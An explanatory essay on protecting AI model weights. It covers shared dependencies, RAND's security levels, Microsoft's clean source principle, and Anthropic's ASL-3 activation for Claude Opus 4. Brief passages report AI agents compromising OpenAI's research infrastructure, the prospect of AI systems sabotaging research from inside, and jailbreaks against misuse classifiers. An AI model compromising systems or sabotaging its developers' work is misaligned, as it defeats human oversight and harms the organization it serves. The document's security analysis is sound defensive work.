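# Why the security of AI model weights depends on the whole organization, not the single training run

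## What a training run shares with the rest of an AI company

The weights of an AI model are the numbers it learns in training. A large language model has billions of them, which its developer stores in files. Anyone with a copy of those files, enough computing power and a rough knowledge of the model's structure can run the model. The companies that train the most capable models therefore count the weights among their most valuable secrets, and a small field of research and policy is devoted to how much protection the weights need, and against whom.

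A developer produces weights in a training run, which is one large computing job, or a linked series of jobs, on a cluster (a large group of connected AI chips). Each run needs a cluster, code and staff, and in practice runs share most of these with one another and with the rest of the company. Security people call anything that both a protected run and other work rely on a shared dependency. An intruder who gains control of one through the less protected work has a way into the protected run. Sharing therefore makes it harder to protect important runs heavily and unimportant ones lightly, and how much harder depends on what the runs share.

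### What a thief gets

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organization RAND, focused on weights because they hold the result of everything expensive about making a model. It cited estimates of $78 million to train OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It put the cost of running a finished model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). A thief who has the weights needs only chips to run the model and its architecture (the structure the weights fit into), which the weights may reveal.

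*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) contrasts the theft of weights with the theft of a training method. A stolen method is useful only to people with the chips, data and engineers to apply it, whereas a stolen weight file works at once. In the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), co-lead of an industry task force on protecting weights from states, points out that a thief can remove the safety training and that the developer no longer controls who uses the model or for what.

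A developer can cancel a stolen password but not a stolen copy of the weights, which keeps working for as long as anyone has it. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, of a leading model leaking irreversibly; the news stories it cited concern Meta in 2023 and the French company Mistral in 2024. According to the US telecommunications agency NTIA, legal demands to take a model down have some force when the model is large or heavily used, because whoever runs it then probably depends on a commercial data center. Such demands would do little against a government with its own data centers.

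### One run from plan to public service

Most of the computing behind a model goes to work other than its final training run. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that final runts took 9.6 percent of what OpenAI spent on research computing in 2024, 22.6 percent at the Chinese company MiniMax and 12.3 percent at its rival Z.ai. The estimates have wide error bars, but most of the spending clearly went to experiments at various scales, the generation of artificial training data, and models that were never released. Researchers test ideas in small runs, then use the ones that work, along with their code, in the final run. If a company gives only the final run extra security, the experiments, code and data behind it get only the company's ordinary protection.

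Code reaches the machines through a build system, which tests each change and then applies it. OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) describes how the company used such a system to configure its research infrastructure and checked the configuration several times a day. OpenAI restricted who could start build jobs, since the build system has access to secrets, and required more than one person to approve a change. These precautions are sensible because everyone's work depends on the build system, and an attacker who took control of it could alter the machines used for any run.

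Next comes pretraining, the long stage in which a model learns from an enormous body of text and other data. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) gives an unusually detailed public account of pretraining a model with 102 billion weights on 63 servers and 504 chips. Five organizations, including the chip maker and the storage supplier, shared one monitoring system. A storage bottleneck appeared at 60 servers that tests on two to four servers had not revealed, and by Lablup's account no single team could have found the cause alone. The largest developers don't usually work in five-firm collaborations, but diagnosing a big run still takes people who understand the storage, the network and the chips, and those people rarely belong to one project.

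Failures further increase the number of people or programs that need access to a training run. Lablup cites Meta's figure of 419 unexpected interruptions during the 54-day pretraining of its largest Llama 3 model, on up to 16,384 chips. With an interruption about every three hours, some person or program must be able to restart the job at any time, which requires an account with substantial control over the run's machines.

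Such accounts belong to the identity system, which is the set of accounts, passwords, keys and permissions that determine what each person or program is allowed to access. In 2024 OpenAI used a commercial identity system from Microsoft and managed its research workloads with Kubernetes, a widely used program for assigning jobs to machines. An in-house service called AccessManager handled requests for permission. Access to stored weights required several approvers and expired after a set period. Other resources could have looser rules, but AccessManager applied the rules for all of them.

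Because machines fail so often, a run regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the weights partway through. Lablup recorded 523 checkpoint events in 55 days, all passing through shared network storage. Besides the weights, a checkpoint includes a higher-precision duplicate of every weight, two running statistics per weight that the training algorithm needs in order to continue, and bookkeeping such as the step count, according to *ByteCheckpoint* (Wan, Han and colleagues, 2024), which describes the system at TikTok's owner, ByteDance. The survey *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024) gives the example of a 980-gigabyte checkpoint for a model with 70 billion weights. That is 14 bytes per weight, as expected from two bytes for the working copy and four each for the duplicate and the two statistics. Someone who only wants to run the model needs just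 the working copy, about 140 gigabytes.

Checkpoints also travel. Wan and colleagues counted how often, over six months, jobs on ByteDance's platform loaded a checkpoint onto a different arrangement of chips from the one that had saved it:

| Reason for loading | Times in six months |
| --- | --- |
| Resuming pretraining | 1,870 |
| Moving a model to another stage of training | 13,080 |
| Evaluation | 19,844 |

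Roughly 95 percent of these checkpoint loads were for something other than the pretraining run. The count excludes restarts on an unchanged arrangement and includes image and video models as well as text, so a single frontier run could look different. Under the platform's older method, a separate job downloaded the checkpoint, rearranged it and uploaded the result as a new file, which left one more copy to guard. The newer system rearranges the data while loading it. Both internal teams and cloud customers start training jobs on this platform.

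Post-training turns the raw model into a useful one. Staff fine-tune it on examples prepared for particular tasks, then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever scores well. This takes fewer chips than pretraining but often more kinds of software, because a model that learns to program has to run programs. These programs run in sealed-off spaces called containers. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that on July 20, 2026, the company temporarily shut down the container service that training relied on, after discovering that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure. Computing for reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams, which had all depended on that service, reworked their setups.

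Evaluation runs alongside both stages. Automatic tests copy intermediate checkpoints onto separate machines to track the model's progress, so even an unfinished model's weights are stored in more than one place, and the people and programs that run the tests can access them. Thiergart said in May 2025 that some developers' weights were still on researchers' own hardware and laptops, a practice she expected to become less common.

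The company's own staff use the model before the public does. OpenAI says that by mid-August 2026 its research organization was getting 3.1 workdays of effort from AI agents for every workday of human labor. The agents write research code, monitor training runs and troubleshoot infrastructure. A model from one run thus helps with later ones, and Thiergart argues that companies should treat such models as a new kind of insider threat.

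Serving a model to the public puts its weights on many more machines, because the machines that answer users must hold them. ZenML's *Scaling Multi-Node GPU Inference on Google Cloud with Kubernetes*, a summary of a 2026 talk by two OpenAI engineers, reports that their team manages the company's clusters for both training and serving, and that some of the serving machines belong to Google.

### Five kinds of attacker, five levels of security

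Whether this sharing is dangerous depends on who is attacking. RAND sorts attacks into five categories of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, by the people, time and money behind them, and defines five matching security levels, SL1 to SL5. A system at SL3, for instance, can probably withstand attacks up to OC3.

| Security level | Attacker it should withstand | Rough size of the operation |
| --- | --- | --- |
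| SL1 | OC1: amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | OC2: professionals who take opportunities as they come | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000, with some attack infrastructure already in place |
| SL3 | OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with far fewer resources but real access |
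| SL4 | OC4: standard operations by leading state-level institutions | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million, with state resources such as legal cover |
| SL5 | OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion, with skills years ahead of public knowledge |

Each budget is a ceiling for one operation, and attackers can try more than once. RAND estimates that the top cyber-capable nations can each mount over 100 OC4 operations a year. It describes systems at SL1 to SL4 as "likely" able to stop the matching attacker, but says only that an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to do so, and in 2024 it thought SL5 was not yet possible. Companies do not publish their security levels, but Thiergart guessed in May 2025 that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving toward SL3, with some well behind.

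RAND pairs each level with a list of protective measures and names five environments in which a model needs protecting:

- model training
- the research environment, meaning work on large trained models, such as fine-tuning, but not research on small ones
- internal deployment, where the company uses the model itself
- public API deployment, where outsiders send requests to the model over the internet
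- on-premises deployment, where another organization runs the model on its own machines

The first four locations follow the stages of a training run fairly closely, and the fifth is in a customer's building. The same weights may be in all five, and a thief needs to steal them from only one.

RAND's definitions assign a security level to a "system" but don't specify how much of a company that includes. One company can protect different things at different levels. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a developer that protects its weights at level 4 and its research ideas at level 2, because it judges the weights to be the more likely target. A per-run tier applies the same idea to individual jobs.

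### A higher tier for one run

A per-run tier is a security level for one training run and its weights, higher or lower than the level of the company's other runs. The organizational baseline is the protection every project gets by default.

Suppose a company owns one cluster of 20,000 chips. A frontier run uses 14,000 of them for three months, and the rest go to a speech model, a small chat model for phones and the weekly retraining of a spam filter. The company sets its baseline at SL2 and puts the frontier run at SL3. This means the frontier checkpoints get their own encryption key, only 30 named people may work on the run, any access to the stored weights requires two approvals, and an egress limit caps how fast data can leave the run's machines.

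Suppose an attacker steals the password of someone on the speech team. That account cannot open the frontier checkpoints, so the tier stops many attackers. A more capable one will use the account to look for a way into other systems, which security people call lateral movement. The same engineers administer the cluster for all four projects. If the attacker gets one administrator's credentials, he can start a job on the frontier run's machines under that run's own account. The job will receive the decryption key just as a legitimate job would, even though the attacker is not on the list of 30 names.

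The company can close this route in two ways. It can bring the administrators, job scheduler, build system, storage and monitoring up to SL3, which also gives the spam filter most of SL3's protections, whether or not it needs them. Or it can build separate versions of these things for the frontier run, which requires more money and staff. Assigning SL3 to the run without changing the rest of the cluster doesn't close the route.

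OpenAI recently put one model in a higher security tier and also made changes closer to raising baseline security. On August 7, 2026, it had preliminary evidence that a model called Astra might have critical cyber capabilities under its safety framework, and it began requiring Astra to run in higher-security research environments. The requirement applied to the model rather than to a single run, and it depended on having separate environments to move the work into. Many Astra jobs had to wait for the move. Over the following week, the chips allocated to Astra-class work fell by 59.2 percent. Allocation to other models rose by 17.2 percent, which offset about 85 percent of the loss, so total computing in the workloads OpenAI analyzed barely changed. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company had also been removing potentially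 vulnerable shared services from its research environment and cutting back standing privileges, which are permissions that accounts hold even when they don't need them.

A company could set one security level for the whole organization, so that every project meets the standard required by the company's most sensitive work. It could set a level for each model based on what that model can do, so that routine work stays quick and cheap. Or it could wall off part of its systems as an enclave and run it under stricter rules than the rest.

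## The case for securing the whole organization

In the example of the 20,000-chip cluster, one administrator's stolen credentials were enough to get past the frontier run's higher security tier. In general, a thief needs only one working route to the weights, so a company that wants one run at SL3 must bring everything that run shares with the rest of the organization up to SL3. A run shares so much that the company might as well secure everything.

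Some steps of this argument are stronger than others. Hardly anyone disputes that an attacker needs only one route to the weights. The record of past break-ins is the main evidence on whether intruders come in through shared systems. The weakest step is the move from securing everything the training run shares with the rest of the company to securing the whole company, which is justified only if nearly all of the company's systems are shared with the run.

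RAND has the most systematic evidence that an attacker needs only one route to the weights. It lists 38 ways to steal them, in nine categories, from attacks on unpatched software to bribery to military takeover. It found that the vast majority have been used in the real world. RAND concludes that strong defenses against one category of attack do not make up for weak defenses against another. A company with faultless software can still lose its weights to a bribed engineer. RAND gives the example of a company whose security is comprehensive except that a less secure copy of the weights exists elsewhere.

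Some of these attacks target the company rather than any one run. RAND describes intelligence agencies that train people to become strong candidates for sensitive jobs, and investors who promote a partnership that gives an outsider legitimate access. A higher security tier for one run might keep a planted employee off that run for a while, but it has no effect on who invests in the company.

### The clean source principle

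Microsoft's incident response team has dealt with attacks on administrators' accounts for nearly a decade, and its advice rests on what *Success criteria for privileged access strategy* calls the clean source principle. Under this principle, everything a system depends on for its security must be at least as trustworthy as the system itself. The document defines a dependency broadly: "Any subject in control of an object is a security dependency of that object." A subject can be a person, an account, a device or a program, and anyone who takes it over also gains control of the object.

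The rule also applies to each dependency, and to that dependency's own dependencies. In the imaginary company, administrators can reach the frontier checkpoints through the job scheduler. The identity system determines who is an administrator, and help-desk staff can reset passwords in that system from their laptops. The weights, the company's most valuable files, therefore depend on a laptop five steps away whose user may never have worked on AI.

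Microsoft's *Defenders think in lists. Attackers think in graphs* blames many failures on how defenders picture their own systems. Defenders keep lists of assets ranked by importance, but security relationships connect those assets in a graph, and an intruder lands somewhere in it and moves along the connections. Microsoft says that most large organizations have many thousands of these control relationships, which build on each other and sometimes loop back, and that attackers often explore them with automated tools. A per-run tier improves the list by marking one run as more important than the others but, taken alone, removes none of the connections.

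Microsoft's current guidance treats an administrator's access as one path made up of the account, the device, any remote-access tool in between, and the interface through which the administrator gives commands. A weakness in any of these exposes the whole path. Microsoft recommends securing identity systems first, because an intruder who controls them can create new privileged accounts and get around the other protections. Microsoft's *Establish a privileged access strategy* also advises closing whole classes of paths instead of hardening single components, because attackers who find one path blocked shift to the easiest one left.

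Securing the whole organization still allows some systems to be protected less than others. Under the clean source principle, whatever controls a system must be as secure as that system, but things that control nothing important can be weaker. Microsoft distinguishes three levels of security (enterprise, specialized and privileged) and allows employees' own unmanaged devices only at the enterprise level, because the assets there are worth relatively little.

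Under this principle, the imaginary company's identity system and help desk also need the frontier run's level of security. The speech team's recordings don't, as long as nobody can get from them to anything that does. The whole company needs the same level only if almost everything there controls the run, or if the company doesn't know what does, which may be more common. A company that has never mapped its thousands of control relationships can't safely decide which systems to leave at SL2.

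### An illustration in numbers

How much a per-run tier can achieve depends on how large the shared risk is compared with the run's own. The figures below are invented to illustrate the reasoning and do not estimate any real company's risk.

Suppose an attacker mounts one campaign against the frontier run. He has a 10 percent chance of getting the weights through things that only this run uses, such as its own code and its own team. He has a 20 percent chance of getting them through something the run shares. Suppose also that the two chances are independent, so that success on one route makes success on the other neither more nor less likely. He fails only if both routes fail:

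chance of theft = 1 − (1 − 0.10) × (1 − 0.20) = 1 − 0.72 = 28 percent

If the company puts the run in a higher tier and cuts the run-specific risk from 10 percent to 1 percent, the chance of theft is 1 − 0.99 × 0.80, or 20.8 percent. Even perfect protection of the run's own systems would leave the shared risk of 20 percent. If the company instead leaves the run alone and halves the shared risk to 10 percent, the chance of theft is 1 − 0.90 × 0.90, or 19 percent. Doing both brings it to 10.9 percent.

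Halving the shared risk also helps the other runs. If the company has four runs, each equally likely to be stolen, an attacker who goes after all of them will steal 1.12 models on average. A higher tier for one run reduces that to 1.05, and halving the shared risk reduces it to 0.76. How much this matters depends on the other three runs. If they are a speech model, a small chat model and a spam filter, protecting them is worth little, and the main difference is in the fourth model's chance of being stolen, which is 20.8 percent with the higher tier and 19 percent with the shared risk halved.

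That narrow margin depends on the numbers chosen. If the run's own systems carried the 20 percent risk and the shared ones the 10 percent, the same arithmetic would favor working on the run. There are reasons to expect shared systems to be the larger risk, since more people use them and more software connects to them, but the formula does not establish this.

The result also changes if the two routes are not independent, or if control of a shared system doesn't always lead to the weights:

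| Assumption | Chance of theft at the start | Run-specific risk cut to 1% | Shared risk halved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The routes are independent | 28% | 20.8% | 19% |
| Any attacker who could succeed on the run's own route would also succeed on the shared one | 20% | 20% | 10% |
| No attacker could succeed on both | 30% | 21% | 20% |
| Independent, but only half of the takeovers of shared systems lead to the weights | 19% | 10.9% | 14.5% |
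| Independent, and no takeover of a shared system leads to the weights | 10% | 1% | 10% |

Some overlap between the routes is likely, because a state agency that can defeat the run's own defenses can probably defeat the shared ones as well. This strengthens the case for working on shared systems. In the extreme case in the second row, a higher tier for the run achieves nothing, because it stops only attackers who can still get in through the shared systems.

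The last two rows favor the per-run tier. The attacker still has a 20 percent chance of taking over a shared system, but he then has to get from there to the weights. With these numbers, the two options protect the run equally well when five in six takeovers lead to the weights. If fewer do, the company protects this run better by hardening it. The argument for securing the whole organization therefore depends on shared systems giving an intruder who controls them a fairly reliable way to the weights.

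Hardening a single training run can obstruct an intruder who arrives through a shared system. A company could require two administrators to approve any job that uses the frontier run's key, or cap the data leaving the run's machines, although RAND's experts disagreed sharply about the value of such output limits. The protection these measures give depends on who can switch them off. If the administrator whose password the attacker stole can also lift the cap, the cap still depends on the security of the shared accounts.

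The table also assumes, contrary to Microsoft's advice, that the attacker doesn't adapt. Suppose he finds the run's own systems closed, puts all his effort into the shared ones, and raises his chance there from 20 to 25 percent. The higher tier then reduces the chance of theft only from 28 percent to about 26. Similarly, a company that secures its shared systems can drive attackers toward the run's own code and staff.

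### What RAND's measures protect

If most of the measures at a given security level apply to the weights themselves, a company could give one training run that level of protection without changing much else. RAND's lists of measures allow a rough check. The tally below counts each main entry in RAND's summary of each security level once, so "advanced red-teaming" (hiring outside experts to attack the company) counts as one measure although it has six parts. It leaves out the entry at each level that requires everything from the levels below. The categories follow RAND's headings. "Weights" covers entries under weight security, and "model" covers defenses against people who trick or copy the model by sending it requests. The remaining entries cover staff, devices, networks, suppliers, testing, the security team and company policy.

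| Level | New measures | Weights | Model | Everything else | Weights as share of new measures | Weights as share of all measures so far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SL1 | 26 | 5 | 0 | 21 | 19% | 19% |
| SL2 | 40 | 8 | 2 | 30 | 20% | 20% |
| SL3 | 40 | 17 | 2 | 21 | 43% | 28% |
| SL4 | 41 | 12 | 2 | 27 | 29% | 29% |
| SL5 | 17 | 10 | 1 | 6 | 59% | 32% |
| All | 164 | 52 | 7 | 105 | 32% | |

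The share of new measures that concern the weights rises from about a fifth at SL1 and SL2 to well over half at SL5. It dips at SL4, mostly because RAND puts six measures that concern the weights under other headings, including tests in which software or staff try to get the weights out. Counting those six brings the SL4 share to 18 of 41, or 44 percent, about the same as at SL3.

Against the strongest attackers, most of the measures RAND adds apply to the weights and the places that hold them, which counts against the view that better security mainly means raising the whole company's level. But each level also requires all the levels below it, so a company at SL3 has 106 measures in force, 72 of which concern neither the weights nor the model. An SL1 company can't reach SL3 just by adding the 17 new weight measures. Even at SL5, less than a third of the total measures concern the weights.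 The running total somewhat overstates the number of general measures, because some are stricter versions of earlier ones. For example, "zero trust", the practice of checking every request even from inside the network, appears at four levels in increasingly demanding forms.

RAND assigns its levels to a "system", so it is unclear how many of the 105 general measures have to cover the whole company. A company could apply the rules on software updates to one group of machines, but other measures are hard to confine. At SL3, RAND wants background checks for all employees and a security team of two dozen people or 5 percent of the company's headcount, whichever is larger. At SL4, it wants the company to vet its investors, who are the same for runs in every tier, and to let the security team veto product decisions.

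Some of the weight measures also protect more than one training run. Of the 52, 13 come under physical security, and most of those protect a building or a room, so a guard at the door of a data center protects every run inside. More important, the SL2 rules on "sensitive interactions" cover opening the weight files, code that can access the weights, and any code or configuration that affects the security of the system. RAND therefore treats the build system and permission settings as part of weight security, much as the clean source principle would.

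Many of the higher-level weight measures, however, separate the weights from the company's other systems. At SL3, machines that store weights or their encryption keys may not run less secure applications. At SL4, RAND wants the weights in a physically separate setup, anything from a single device to a whole data center, with a few controlled connections to the outside. At SL5, it expects the training environment to be on a completely isolated network. These measures suit a separately secured zone at least as well as a uniformly secure company.

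A count of measures gives the same weight to a locked screen and an isolated network, so it can only show where RAND focuses. RAND notes that its experts agreed more about which measures belong at each level than about which matter most. They did agree overwhelmingly on the importance of two. Well-built basic infrastructure, which lets a security team see and control what happens across its systems, supports the case for securing the whole organization. Confidential computing, in which hardware keeps data encrypted or isolated even while a program is using it, is a reason to focus on the weights themselves.

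### Layers with a common foundation

Because an attacker needs only one route to the weights, defenders usually layer their defenses so that an intruder who gets through one barrier meets another. RAND sets a minimum of two independent layers at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. Each layer should hold even if all the others fail, and if a tester breaks one, that counts as a failure of the whole system's security.

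Shared dependencies can make layers less independent than they look. Suppose, again only for illustration, that an attacker has a 20 percent chance of beating each of two layers. If the layers are independent, he beats both 4 percent of the time. Now suppose both layers accept the same company logins, and he has a 10 percent chance of taking over the login system, which opens them both. His overall chance is 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.04, or 13.6 percent. Adding two more such layers would lower it only to about 10.1 percent, because taking over the login system would still open them all.

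Shared logins are perhaps the best argument for securing the whole organization, because they can undermine even a company that has carefully protected its frontier training run. If every barrier around that run trusts the accounts used by the rest of the company, adding more barriers gains little. The company has to secure its login system to the same level as the frontier run, or give some of the barriers a separate login system.

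### The advantages of sharing, and the cost of one high level

Building separate protections for each system has its own dangers. NIST, the US government's standards agency, uses the term "common controls" for protections that one part of an organization provides and many systems inherit. Its *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* lists examples including account and identity management, physical protection, staff security, monitoring and audit logs. In an AI company, these are largely what a frontier run shares with other systems. According to NIST's *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations*, common controls spread the cost over many systems and often give a more standardized, stable and secure result than building the same protection several times. RAND similarly advises companies whose security spending is near SL1 or SL2 to use existing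 products, because a homemade system will probably introduce more weaknesses than it fixes. A separate login system built in a hurry by a small team for one run could well be less secure than the company's main one.

NIST expects the people responsible for a system to determine whether the protection it inherits matches the risk it faces, although the provider is responsible for assessing the common controls themselves. In the imaginary company, the identity team might have built an SL2 service for four projects, three of which need only SL2. Unless someone on the frontier run checks what attacks that service can withstand, the run will have SL3 rules but rely on SL2 logins.

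NIST has agencies rate each federal system low, moderate or high according to the harm a breach would do, rather than recommending one level for everybody. A single agency therefore normally runs systems at several levels. NIST suggests that organizations consider whether high-impact systems on a shared network are separate from low-impact ones. It also warns that its standard sets of measures do not assume attacks by insiders or by the patient, well-funded intruders typical of state operations, and that organizations facing either will probably need more. An AI company that applied the "high" set to every system it owned would have a strong baseline but no special provision for the attackers at SL3 and above.

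The burden of a uniform security level depends on how high it is. RAND describes SL2 as mostly fundamentals and good industry practice, applied comprehensively to leave no blind spots, and its experts largely agreed about what that involves. A company with valuable weights seems to have little reason to leave any project below that level. At higher levels, the rules interfere with research. Many existing workflows, including popular software for debugging models and studying their inner workings, would break RAND's SL3 rules because they give the user full access to the weights. At SL4, popular machine-learning platforms would probably fail the security review, and securing or replacing them would take a very large effort.

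Such strict rules would slow down the speech team and the maintainers of the spam filter, and they could also weaken security. Microsoft warns that overly strict rules lead people to work outside the approved systems. A researcher who moves a checkpoint to an unapproved server to finish an experiment creates another copy of the weights that is less protected than the others.

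## The case for matching security to each model

A researcher on the speech team has little reason to care about rules meant to keep a far more dangerous model away from a spy agency. If the company applied its strictest rules only to models whose theft could do serious harm, most of its staff would rarely have to deal with them. The imaginary company does this by putting only its frontier run at SL3.

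Whether it makes sense to match security to each model depends on what a thief could do with each one. The harm that theft would do to the public can be estimated by multiplying each possible attacker's chance of getting the weights by the harm he could do with them beyond what he could already do, then adding up the results. Better security lowers the chance of theft, but if a model adds nothing to any attacker's abilities, the estimated harm is zero whatever the company spends on security.

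The figures in this table are invented. The assumed chance that an attempt by a criminal gang to steal a model succeeds is 20 percent at SL2, 5 percent at SL3 and 1 percent at SL4. For a state agency, the chances are 80, 70 and 20 percent. Harm is in arbitrary units.

| Model | Extra harm if the gang has it | Extra harm if the agency has it | Expected harm at SL2 | At SL3 | At SL4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
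| Spam filter | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Model that helps amateurs | 100 | 5 | 24 | 8.5 | 2 |
| Model that helps amateurs and experts | 100 | 100 | 100 | 75 | 21 |

Securing the spam filter above SL2 does nothing for the public, though the company may have commercial reasons to do it. For the model that helps amateurs, SL3 removes about two-thirds of the expected harm. SL3 barely hinders the state agency, but the agency's experts already know most of what that model could teach them. If the model helps experts too, SL3 removes only a quarter of the expected harm, and the company needs SL4 to remove most of it.

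Strict security also leaves fewer chips idle when it applies to fewer models. When OpenAI raised security for Astra alone, other models' jobs took up most of the chips that Astra's delayed jobs left idle. If it had raised security for every model at once, far fewer jobs would have been available to use those chips.

### What triggers the duty

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, built this reasoning into its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023. When it announced the policy's third version, Anthropic (2026) described the original idea as a set of if-then commitments. If a model passed a capability threshold, meaning a specified level of dangerous ability, the company would adopt stricter safeguards against misuse and theft. It grouped these safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with ASL-2 as the baseline and ASL-3 as the next step up. This scale is separate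 from RAND's, despite the similar numbering. By Anthropic's account, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months.

Anthropic's page of policy updates (2026) lists "proportional" first among the qualities the company wants in the governance of AI risk, and the company has both added and removed protections on that ground. According to the change log in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in October 2024 Anthropic dropped a promise to defend ASL-2 models against distillation, which means copying a model by training another on its answers. It reasoned that ASL-2 models had not yet reached potentially harmful thresholds.

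In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which was in force when the company first activated ASL-3, Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable. A model's abilities trigger the policy's security standard, but the company has to meet it. Under the policy wording reproduced in Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company must evaluate whether its measures "make us highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights".

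The corresponding deployment standard, which deals with misuse by customers, depends more on who is using the model and where. Anthropic can give trusted users a version with fewer safeguards if other controls, such as vetting and monitoring, provide equivalent assurance. Anthropic must also document how its models meet both standards when they run on a partner's machines. The baseline security standard, ASL-2, mostly covers the company itself, including staff training, visitor logs, suppliers and incident response, although it also limits where staff may keep copies of weights.

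### Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4

The ASL-3 activation of May 2025 is the best-documented case of a company raising security because of one model. A model would cross the relevant threshold if it could significantly help people with a basic scientific education to obtain, produce or deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

Anthropic judged that an earlier model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was far enough below the threshold to stay at ASL-2. But that model had improved somewhat on tests related to biological weapons, and the company expected later models to approach or cross the threshold. It therefore decided to prepare the ASL-3 protections for its next most advanced model, even if it had not yet established that the model needed them. It wanted the protections ready before they became necessary, and it expected to need practice running them.

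Claude Opus 4, the next most advanced model, clearly outperformed Claude 3.7 Sonnet on some of the weapons-related tests, and some outside testers reported that it performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tested. Anthropic still had not determined that Opus 4 required ASL-3, but it could no longer rule this out. It therefore activated the standard as a precaution, continued its evaluation, and said it might return the model to ASL-2. It determined that Opus 4 did not need the stricter ASL-4.

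Claude Sonnet 4, developed alongside Opus 4, had improved more modestly and did not approach the thresholds. Anthropic announced ASL-3 for Opus 4 only. On the per-model view, this is how a policy should work, because the two models had different capabilities and so called for different safeguards.

Building the safeguards had taken much longer than making the decision. In October 2024, seven months before the activation, Anthropic published descriptions of 17 kinds of security control that it planned for ASL-3 and noted that many were already in place. Only four of the descriptions mention model weights. The others cover areas such as laptops, suppliers, cloud settings, logs and offices. By May 2025 the company had added more than 100 controls, and most of those it described would have protected Sonnet 4 as well.

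### Which controls can follow one model

Anthropic reserved the right to turn off the ASL-3 measures if it found that a model they covered had not crossed the threshold. How much it could have turned off for Opus 4 alone depends on what each measure applies to.

| Control | What it acts on | Could the company switch it off for one model? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Misuse classifiers | Requests to a model and its answers | Yes, and even for one customer |
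| Two-party approval | Staff access to weights | Yes, if permissions are set separately for each model |
| Egress limits | Computing environments that hold weights | Only if the model has an environment to itself |
| Extra code review | Code repositories that contain weights or security infrastructure | For the model's own repository, but not for shared security code |
| Software allowlisting | Company laptops and other staff devices | No |
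| Security staff, 5.2 percent of employees | The whole company | No |

Misuse classifiers are the clearest example of a safeguard that can be applied model by model. They are separate AI models that check users' messages and Claude's answers and block a narrow range of harmful material, at first only about biological weapons. Anthropic deployed them for Opus 4 after testing them on Claude 3.7 Sonnet in a contest that paid outsiders for getting past them. Anthropic can also exempt vetted customers from some of the blocking. Classifiers use extra computing power on every request and sometimes block legitimate work, so a company benefits from leaving them off models that don't need them.

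They give no protection against theft, because a thief who runs the weights on his own machines runs them without the classifiers.

Two-party approval is the anti-theft control that is easiest to apply to a single model. An employee who wants access to weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's consent, and the permission then expires. Anthropic described this as a rule for model weights in general, but a company could require it for one model's files and not another's. Egress limits are harder to apply to a single model, because if Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 share an environment, they also share its cap on outgoing data.

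Allowlisting lets only approved programs run on staff devices. An engineer who works on Opus 4 in the morning and Sonnet 4 in the afternoon uses the same laptop for both, so an intruder who takes it over in the afternoon still controls it the next morning. Models also share security staff. Anthropic had expected ASL-3 to require 5 to 10 percent of its employees to work in security and related areas, and it had just reached 5.2 percent. It would still have needed these people if it had returned Opus 4 to ASL-2, because they also ran the monitoring and reviewed the infrastructure that every model depended on.

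Most of the ASL-3 security standard came to cover the whole company, whichever model prompted it. This weakens the claim that per-model security lets a company protect some models cheaply, because exempting Sonnet 4 from laptop controls would save nothing. But some controls can apply to a single model, including several that researchers notice most, such as the SL3 limits on debugging tools. A company could spare researchers much of the inconvenience by keeping laptop, login and staff security high for everyone, but requiring approvals and restricting tools only for its dangerous models.

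The evidence on how much ASL-3 slows research comes almost entirely from Anthropic itself. In 2025 the company reported that it had tightened code review without significantly slowing its engineers, partly by having Claude help review routine changes. In February 2026 it said that it had implemented ASL-3 "at reasonable costs to the operation of the company". If so, the case for matching security to each model is weak at this level, because a company can protect all its models to the same standard without much burden. Anthropic doubted that this would hold at higher levels, and cited RAND's view that SL5 would probably require help from the national security community. Matching security to the model matters most when the security is too burdensome to apply to every model.

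### The insiders Anthropic left out

A company that sets security by what a model can do must also decide which thieves it will not try to stop. With ASL-3, Anthropic aimed to stop politically motivated hackers, criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies, most of its own employees, and state programs that attack many targets at once. It left out state programs that single out Anthropic, and about ten non-state groups with comparable resources, because testing should confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase these groups' ability to do harm. The same reasoning supports SL3 for the imaginary model that helps amateurs.

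ASL-3 also covers only some of the threats from Anthropic's own staff. It covers "basic" insiders, who have no permanent or temporary access to systems that process the weights. It excludes "sophisticated" insiders, who have permanent access or can request temporary access, and any insider whom a state has compromised. Anthropic narrowed the standard in May 2025, the month the company first activated it. Until Version 2.2 took effect on May 14, the policy had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders".

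Anthropic gives its reasons in the change log of its current policy. The weapons threshold concerns large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, which is more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak (a prompting method that reliably gets past a model's defenses) than through theft. The few employees who could steal the weights don't change the risk much. The other threshold that called for ASL-3 security concerned AI systems that could automate entry-level AI research. The company feared that such systems would sabotage its work from inside, which requires no theft.

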